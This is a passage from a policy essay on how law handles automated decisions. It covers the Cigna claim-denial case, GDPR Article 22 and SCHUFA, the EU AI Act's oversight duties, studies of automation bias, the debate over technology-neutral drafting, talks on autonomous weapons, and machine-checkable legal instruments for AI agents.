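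Whether a patient needed a test is a medical question, and a code can miss the answer. This weakens Cigna's best argument, which is that a doctor adds little when the only question is whether two codes match. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a Maryland man's deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor gave his case individual attention but upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

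Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled on the company's request to end the case, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cigna's policies said that a medical director decided what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the software. The judge answered that the policy's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California statute also reserves denials based on medical necessity for licensed professionals, and the judge thought a doctor could not even supervise the software in 1.2 seconds.

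Neither the policy nor the part of the statute that the judge relied on mentioned software, so the order supports the view that existing law is enough. But the same order dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their insurance that entitled them to the tests. They may be able to make Cigna change how it handles claims without showing that it owed any of them money for a particular test. A duty to have a person decide is separate from a duty to decide correctly, so a patient can win on the first and still have to pay for the test.

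In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information. No court has yet decided who is right. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two of the six original plaintiffs remained. They planned to ask the judge in October to let them represent other patients, and arguments on that request were due to run until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

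### Legal tests for a real decision

The best-known legal test is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, laws that authorise the practice, and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result.

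A rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means can be evaded by having a clerk press the button. European data protection authorities partly closed this loophole in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, a person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain included a similar idea, "meaningful human involvement", in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the Act also relaxed the restrictions on most automated decisions.

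In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it to her.

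The court thus looked at who had shaped the result, regardless of who signed the letter. That reasoning would cover many cases in which a person merely approves a machine's output. It is less clear how it applies when the person relies on the output only in part. A bank that refuses 98 out of 100 people with low scores presumably draws strongly on the score, and one that refuses 40 probably doesn't, but the judgment contains no figure. A high rate of agreement isn't proof of carelessness, since a careful officer will usually agree with a score that is usually right.

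Article 22 may also change, as the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The package had not passed by July 2026, when the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement about its content had delayed a vote.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the overseers training, authority and support.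 Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand through an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include credit scoring and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. For other high-risk systems, the duties start in 2028.

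Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems used to reclaim benefits, but Robodebt might fall outside it even once the article applies. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and Robodebt spread a year's income over 26 fortnights, which is plain arithmetic. Cigna's description of PxDx as simple sorting would support the same argument. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap because it applies to any kind of automated processing.

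### Laws that require a clinician

Several American states have responded to such stories by passing laws about medical claims. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide, considering the patient's own history and circumstances, and regulators may inspect the tool. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited insurers from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

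Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the conduct alleged against Cigna, because it describes what the doctor must do as well as who must do it. But none of these laws sets a time for the review, and independent judgement is hard to prove from outside. An insurer's records show when a doctor opened and signed a file, but not what she thought about in between.

In the Cigna order, the judge observed that under this requirement Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets a machine make these decisions. Some people would probably choose one if denials were accurate and appeals were easy. The risk would be hard to judge beforehand, since few buyers know how often their insurer's software is wrong.

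### How well do people check machines?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty software look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff.

Later experiments mostly support the first point, though they also show where people do better. In a 2023 mammography study, German radiologists each read 50 images with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, so expertise helped but did not prevent the problem.

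Training may not prevent it either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Haste cannot explain much of the difference, because the doctors had about twelve and a half minutes per case, nearly as long as the reviewers in the imaginary office had before the software arrived.

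Reviewers may also fail to correct a system's bias. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected their choices.

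The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In a 2025 study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer. A time limit did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them worse. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

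Volume probably does harm in a different way, by making mistakes seem rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Someone who approves a thousand correct decisions in a row may stop expecting a wrong one, and those runs get longer as the software improves. Reading a claim is a different task from searching a picture, so the percentages won't transfer directly.

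People may also lose the skill that oversight depends on. A 2025 study of 19 doctors in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after their clinics began using AI for some patients. The doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result is worrying for any rule that relies on a person stepping in when the machine fails.

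These experiments put people in far better conditions than the Cigna documents describe. A doctor clearly can't assess a claim in 1.2 seconds, but the experiments show that even people with a decent amount of time, training and expertise leave many of the machine's errors uncorrected.

### Repairing the review

A minimum review time would rule out the fastest denials. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. At $150 an hour, that is $12.50 per denial, less than a tenth of the $135 saved by refusing a nerve test. An insurer could afford this, and would have a reason to drop denials that saved little. But a reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes while doing something else, and Qazi's trial shows that attentive doctors make mistakes too. A fixed time would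 also waste effort on easy cases.

**A cap on cases per reviewer** has much the same effect and is easier to check, because an inspector only has to count signatures. With a limit of 50 denials a day, Cigna would have needed about 150 doctors. A cap also protects people the system would otherwise reach for the first time, because an agency that wants to accuse twice as many people of owing money must first hire twice as many reviewers. The drawback is delay for people waiting for help. Legislators can reduce it by applying the cap only to decisions that go against somebody and letting software approve the rest. Cigna's system already pays matching claims automatically.

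Sampling audits cope best with large numbers of decisions. An auditor takes a random sample and decides each case afresh before seeing the machine's answer. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one error, whether the office made 10,000 decisions or ten million. Checking a sample of Robodebt cases against payslips would have revealed the averaging problem in a few weeks. Samples of this size usually miss rare errors, however. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing among 100. An audit also helps people outside the sample only if the auditor can order the office to reopen similar cases.

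Auditors can also test reviewers by secretly giving them decisions known to be wrong. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. These tests measure whether people are paying attention, and may keep them alert by making errors less rare. They take some time and may reduce goodwill among staff.

**Automated checks of the automated system** are the only repair that can cover every case at almost no cost. A second program could have flagged every debt where the tax record showed that a job had ended before the benefits began. But a program that checks only whether the first one followed its instructions would have approved every Robodebt debt, because the software did what officials wanted. A second program trained on the same data may also repeat the first one's mistakes. These checks are good at finding malfunctions, but a person has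 to ask whether the instructions are lawful.

Appeals remain necessary because only the person concerned may know a relevant fact, such as a refund from a landlord. But they are a poor way to find out how well a system works, because few people appeal. Platforms' dispute rates are tiny, Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal, and people who received Robodebts went to the tribunal far less often than that. An office can rely less on appeals by having a person review each decision before it takes effect. If an officer had needed to check payslips and approve each Robodebt before the department took money from anyone's account, people who never complained would also have had some protection.

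Green's more demanding proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show by testing that its staff can oversee it, before citing their oversight as a safeguard. The tests would be imperfect, because people concentrate harder when they know they are being watched. But they would make the agency measure the share of the machine's mistakes that its reviewers catch, a figure missing from the accounts of both Robodebt and Cigna.

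## If a rule must change, must it name the technology?

Lawmakers and courts can respond to AI decisions in at least four ways, and only one of them needs a definition of AI, though politicians often talk as if they had to choose between leaving the law alone and "regulating AI". For example, a cap on how many claims a doctor may refuse in a day would change insurance law without mentioning software, while a ban on refusals by AI would name the tool.

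**A court can reinterpret the old standard.** The common law once held that a landowner owned the air above a plot "up to the heavens". Read literally, this would have made every flight a trespass against thousands of people. In 1923 a Minnesota court dismissed the doctrine as a product of "an age of primitive industrial development", according to Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021). The judge needed no statute about aeroplanes, but could rule only because somebody had sued.

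**A rule can attach a duty to volume, speed or size.** The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess their services' risks every year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply whether software or staff moderate the content. The drawback is that smaller services can also cause harm. A service with 44 million users escapes these duties, and so does a small site that specialises in vile content.

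A rule can limit the pace of decisions directly, as trading pauses and price bands do in the stock market. In 2011 Austria began limiting petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, though they could cut prices at any time. The rule applied both to a manager changing the sign by hand and to a program tracking every rival's prices in the city.

A rule can name the technology it restricts. In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, through a protocol, or supplementary agreement, to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The law of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments could have argued for decades about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. The protocol settled the question before any army had used such lasers widely.

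Whether a rule names a technology doesn't determine how much it leaves to judgement. Crootof and Ard compare a town's rule that people using leaf blowers must take reasonable steps to limit the nuisance with a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night. The first rule names a machine but leaves what counts as reasonable to judgement, while the second sets an exact limit without naming any machine.

### Ohm's case for naming it

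Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argued for technology-specific law in an article on surveillance in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He thinks Congress treats neutrality as a principle when it is only one choice among others. His main example is the pen register, a device that recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone line. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the police needed a court order to use one, but the court had to grant it if the government certified that the information was relevant to an investigation.

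The 1986 definition covered only a device attached to a "telephone line". In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress replaced it in the USA PATRIOT Act with wording that covers all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The same lenient terms now applied to records of whom people emailed and which internet addresses they contacted. These records can reveal much more than a list of telephone numbers, because people use the internet to read as well as to talk to each other.

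Ohm accepts that similar technologies deserve similar treatment, but he objects that legislators who use neutral wording decide in advance that all future technologies will be similar. A neutral law avoids the gaps a narrow one can leave, but it does so by covering things it should not. In 1994, for example, Congress required telecommunications companies to build their systems so that the police could tap them. The hearings were almost entirely about digital telephone exchanges, but the law's wording was general. In 2005 regulators extended the requirement to broadband and internet calls, over the protests of privacy groups, universities and libraries.

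He also sees an advantage in laws that go out of date. A law that covers only telephones stops applying when people move to something else, and an agency that wants the same power over the new medium has to go back to Congress. Ohm calls this a technology sunset. An ordinary sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date, as when Congress passed a surveillance statute for only six months in 2007. A technology sunset comes when circumstances change, which may be sooner or later than anyone expected.

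Supporters of neutral law often cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which treated satellite and cable communications differently. Most international calls then travelled by satellite, and intelligence agencies could monitor a foreigner abroad with hardly any formalities. By 2006 about 99% of long-distance traffic went through fibre-optic cables, so agencies needed court orders to monitor foreigners whom Congress had never meant to protect. Officials complained that the outcome depended on how a call was carried.

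The agencies were right that the distinction had become arbitrary. But because the wording was outdated, they had to explain themselves to Congress, which changed the law for a trial period in 2007 and again, for longer, in 2008. The new text will cover future networks too, so the agencies will have less reason to go back to Congress.

Ohm's sunset protects people only if an agency needs permission to act, a limitation that matters for AI. If the law instead restricts something the agency could otherwise do freely, the agency gains when the law goes out of date. The American law on phone companies' records is an example, because it does not cover data brokers. A legislature that wants the effect Ohm describes has to combine a general prohibition with narrow, named permissions.

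In copyright, Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, similarly doubted that old rules would suit new technologies. The US Copyright Act covers copies made by any method "now known or later developed", so that old and new technologies face the same liability and Congress needn't keep revising the statute. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply, accepts much of the criticism but blames some of the bad results on judges who did not apply the neutral approach faithfully. That may be true, but neutral drafting is a weak safeguard if it works only when judges are unusually faithful to it.

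### Two laws that aged

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act is also one of the best arguments against Ohm. Under the 1986 text, the police need a warrant to make a provider hand over an email stored for 180 days or less. For an older email, they need only a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant. This made some sense when storage was expensive and people downloaded their messages, since a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. People now keep their email on the server, so the rule gives less protection to the older messages that make up most of their correspondence.

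A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored email whatever its age. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to remove the 180-day rule, but the Senate did not act. Outdated laws do not always get updated, and a technology sunset probably works when the people it inconveniences are powerful. The satellite rule hindered intelligence agencies, which had influence in Congress and got it changed within about two years. The email rule slightly harmed millions of people and was convenient for the police.

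The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides evidence for both sides. Its definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. During the negotiations, industry and member states' governments pressed for a narrower definition based on machine learning. The wider wording has left room for techniques that nobody had invented yet, but it still excludes simple calculations such as Robodebt's.

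The rest of the original text soon became outdated. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 imposed duties according to a system's purpose, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, and legislators had to add separate rules for "general-purpose" models late in the process. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself.

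They objected on grounds of neutrality, and following their advice would have left the most widely used AI systems largely outside the Act. The rules that passed require developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exceptions. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

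Such a precise threshold can become outdated as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations this year would be over the threshold, but an equally capable one next year would take 0.9 × 10²⁵ and be under it. The drafters partly foresaw this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and can designate a model that falls below it. It must also review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year.

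Both sides can also cite the EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. Dickinson, who thinks technology-specific laws become outdated and attract lobbyists, could fairly call it proof. Legislators had promised detailed duties before the technical standards for meeting them were ready, and companies had both a reason and an opportunity to press for delay. A defender of the Act could answer that legislators corrected a timetable, which they can do more easily than judges can correct a doctrine. Both readings are reasonable, and because of the delay, there is little evidence yet of how the high-risk rules work.

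How widely a rule applies may matter more than whether it names the technology. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) thought extra regulation was probably necessary but that a single set of rules for AI was a mistake, because its uses are too varied. One gap was in discrimination law, which mostly protects people only on listed grounds, such as skin colour. An AI system can sort people into new groups and treat one of them badly without using any listed ground. A legislature could close that gap with a wider rule on unfair treatment, which need not mention AI.

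### Who keeps the law up to date

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, thinks the argument about drafting is largely beside the point. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, works through an imaginary car safety rule to show why:

1. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes shuts out other brakes that work as well.
2. A rule that every car must stop within a set distance treats all brakes fairly. But it shuts out a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits.
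3. A rule against harmful collisions would let that car in, but would say nothing sensible about a machine that could pass through solid objects.
4. A rule that everyone must act so as to preserve human life covers every possible invention, and no manufacturer would know what to do about it.

Each step toward more general wording makes the rule last longer but also makes it less specific. Some goals, such as limiting market power, can be stated generally, but most need details that become outdated. New technology can also change the effect of a generally worded rule. Some American states let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Legislators meant to keep the range open, since fencing a large farm was expensive. After barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers fenced their land, and the same statutes helped to close the range.

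Bennett Moses concludes that the legal system as a whole should be technology-neutral. Legislatures should set fairly general goals and let expert agencies write and revise the details. Judges should interpret rules according to their purpose, and law reform bodies should look for rules that a new technology has disrupted. The record in trading supports this, since ESMA was able to extend European trading rules to machine learning in a briefing, without waiting for a new directive.

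There are two difficulties. First, her account of American agencies relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, so American agencies now have less freedom to keep old statutes working. Second, Ohm worries that letting an agency revise the rules makes sense when it polices others, as ESMA does, but much less sense when the rules restrain the agency itself, as surveillance laws do.

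Crootof and Ard offer a method for particular cases. It starts by identifying the kind of doubt a new technology has raised. The doubt may be about whether the old law applies, whether a law that does apply still achieves its aim, or which institution should decide. Next, lawmakers should choose openly between a permissive approach, which allows the technology until someone proves harm, and a precautionary one. Only then should they decide whether to stretch the old law, write a new one or rethink the whole scheme.

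The choice of approach is the most useful part because it determines who has to get the law changed if the first guess was wrong. Under a permissive rule, the people harmed must organise, though they are often scattered and may not know they are victims. Under a precautionary rule, the companies that want to sell the product must organise, and they usually can. This is an argument for some caution, but it leaves out customers who would have benefited from a product that never appeared, and who are as scattered as the victims.

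Crootof and Ard also warn that the law can keep relying on an analogy after it stops being useful. Two interwar treaties held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine that surfaces to rescue a merchant crew gives up its main protection, and navies have largely ignored the rule, which is technically still in force. The method doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration, so it won't settle a dispute between people who disagree about the risks, but it does help show what they disagree about.

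### Autonomous weapons

States have argued for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) about whether to make special rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

Governments disagree about whether the law of war is enough for these weapons, though few say it doesn't apply. Jurist, a legal news service, reported in November 2026 that Russia considers existing law sufficient and that the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. Most of the participating governments replied that existing law wasn't designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that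 supported negotiating one or were open to it.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the proposal as its supporters tried to keep both countries on board. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the sequence is clear enough:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
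|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

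A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment seems more justified, since Russia and the United States can each refuse a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

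Russia's legal argument is stronger than its motives might suggest. The duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, which includes a commander who releases a weapon that will pick its own targets. If nobody can foresee what the weapon will hit, the commander can't take proper precautions, and the attack is arguably unlawful under existing law.

But existing law doesn't specify how much one decision can cover. A commander might release a weapon over a single airfield for ten minutes, or over a province for a month, and could claim in either case to have made the decision. A new rule could limit the area, duration and kinds of target, as the ICRC has proposed. Such a rule would both name the technology and restrict its pace.

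If a treaty defined autonomous weapons by the absence of a human, Lavender and Maven would fall outside it, because an officer approved each strike, even if the approval took 20 seconds. A government could escape the rules by having someone press a button. ESMA had to close the same kind of loophole in European trading law. The definition would also cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, a weapon few people object to.

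The ICRC and others therefore ask for "meaningful human control". Crootof and Ard point out that such a phrase can help states agree because they understand it in very different ways. Such agreement may be a useful start, but it leaves the dispute to whoever interprets the treaty.

The remaining possibility is a treaty outside the CCW. Governments that were tired of waiting for consensus did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty has more than a hundred members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably have clearer rules, but it would probably not bind several of the armies best able to build such weapons.

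### Checking the law at machine speed

Another proposal would leave the content of most legal duties alone and change how people carry them out. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, start from the problem of AI agents, programs that buy, negotiate and send data on somebody's behalf. Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to enter a system. They don't establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly gave it that authority, and courts answer such questions slowly. The proposed design would work roughly like this:

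1. An independent register records the agent and ties it to at least one identified person or company.
2. A "smart legal instrument", a contract-like document with clauses that a computer can apply, sets out what the agent may do. Cryptography attaches it to the agent.
3. When the agent tries to act, software compares the act with the instrument, including any law that the instrument brings in, as it stands at that moment.
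4. The system records the verdict, and the responsible person can revoke the agent's authority.

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies from approved sellers for up to $10,000 an order. If the agent tries to place an order for $12,000, the check blocks it before any money moves. Knight Capital lacked this control on its share orders, and here it is extended to contracts in general.

The register looks like the most valuable part, because a person harmed by an agent could find out whom to sue, which is often the hardest step. But the gap in the law may be narrower than Blycha and colleagues suggest. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, accusing it of developing and testing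 powerful models without adequate safeguards. Existing law can be used against a company that has been identified, but California did not file its case until four months after one of the incidents.

Software can apply duties that come down to a number, a date, a list or a permission, such as spending limits, deadlines, bans on dealing with named parties and requirements to keep records. Blycha and colleagues distinguish such fixed clauses from those that need "semantic evaluation", where software has to interpret what the words mean. A clause requiring a "reasonable price" is an example. A program can judge whether a price is reasonable, and may usually be right, but its judgment is a prediction of what a court would say and does not bind the court.

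Some duties resist coding for other reasons:

- **Weighing unlike things.** A programmer who wrote a formula for proportionality would be making the decision that the law gives to the commander.
- **Facts outside the system.** A check on the Minab strike would have passed if it relied on the old record that listed the school as part of a naval base.
- **Effects across many actors.** Every order in a crash can be within its limit, and an agent's instrument covers only that agent.
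- **Personal consideration.** If a statute entitles a patient to a doctor's independent judgement, a correct verdict from a program does not satisfy it.

Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as a case of automated decisions without enough legal control. Their check would have helped only if someone had written into it that averaging income cannot prove a debt. The officials who ignored the tribunal on that point would have had to approve that text.
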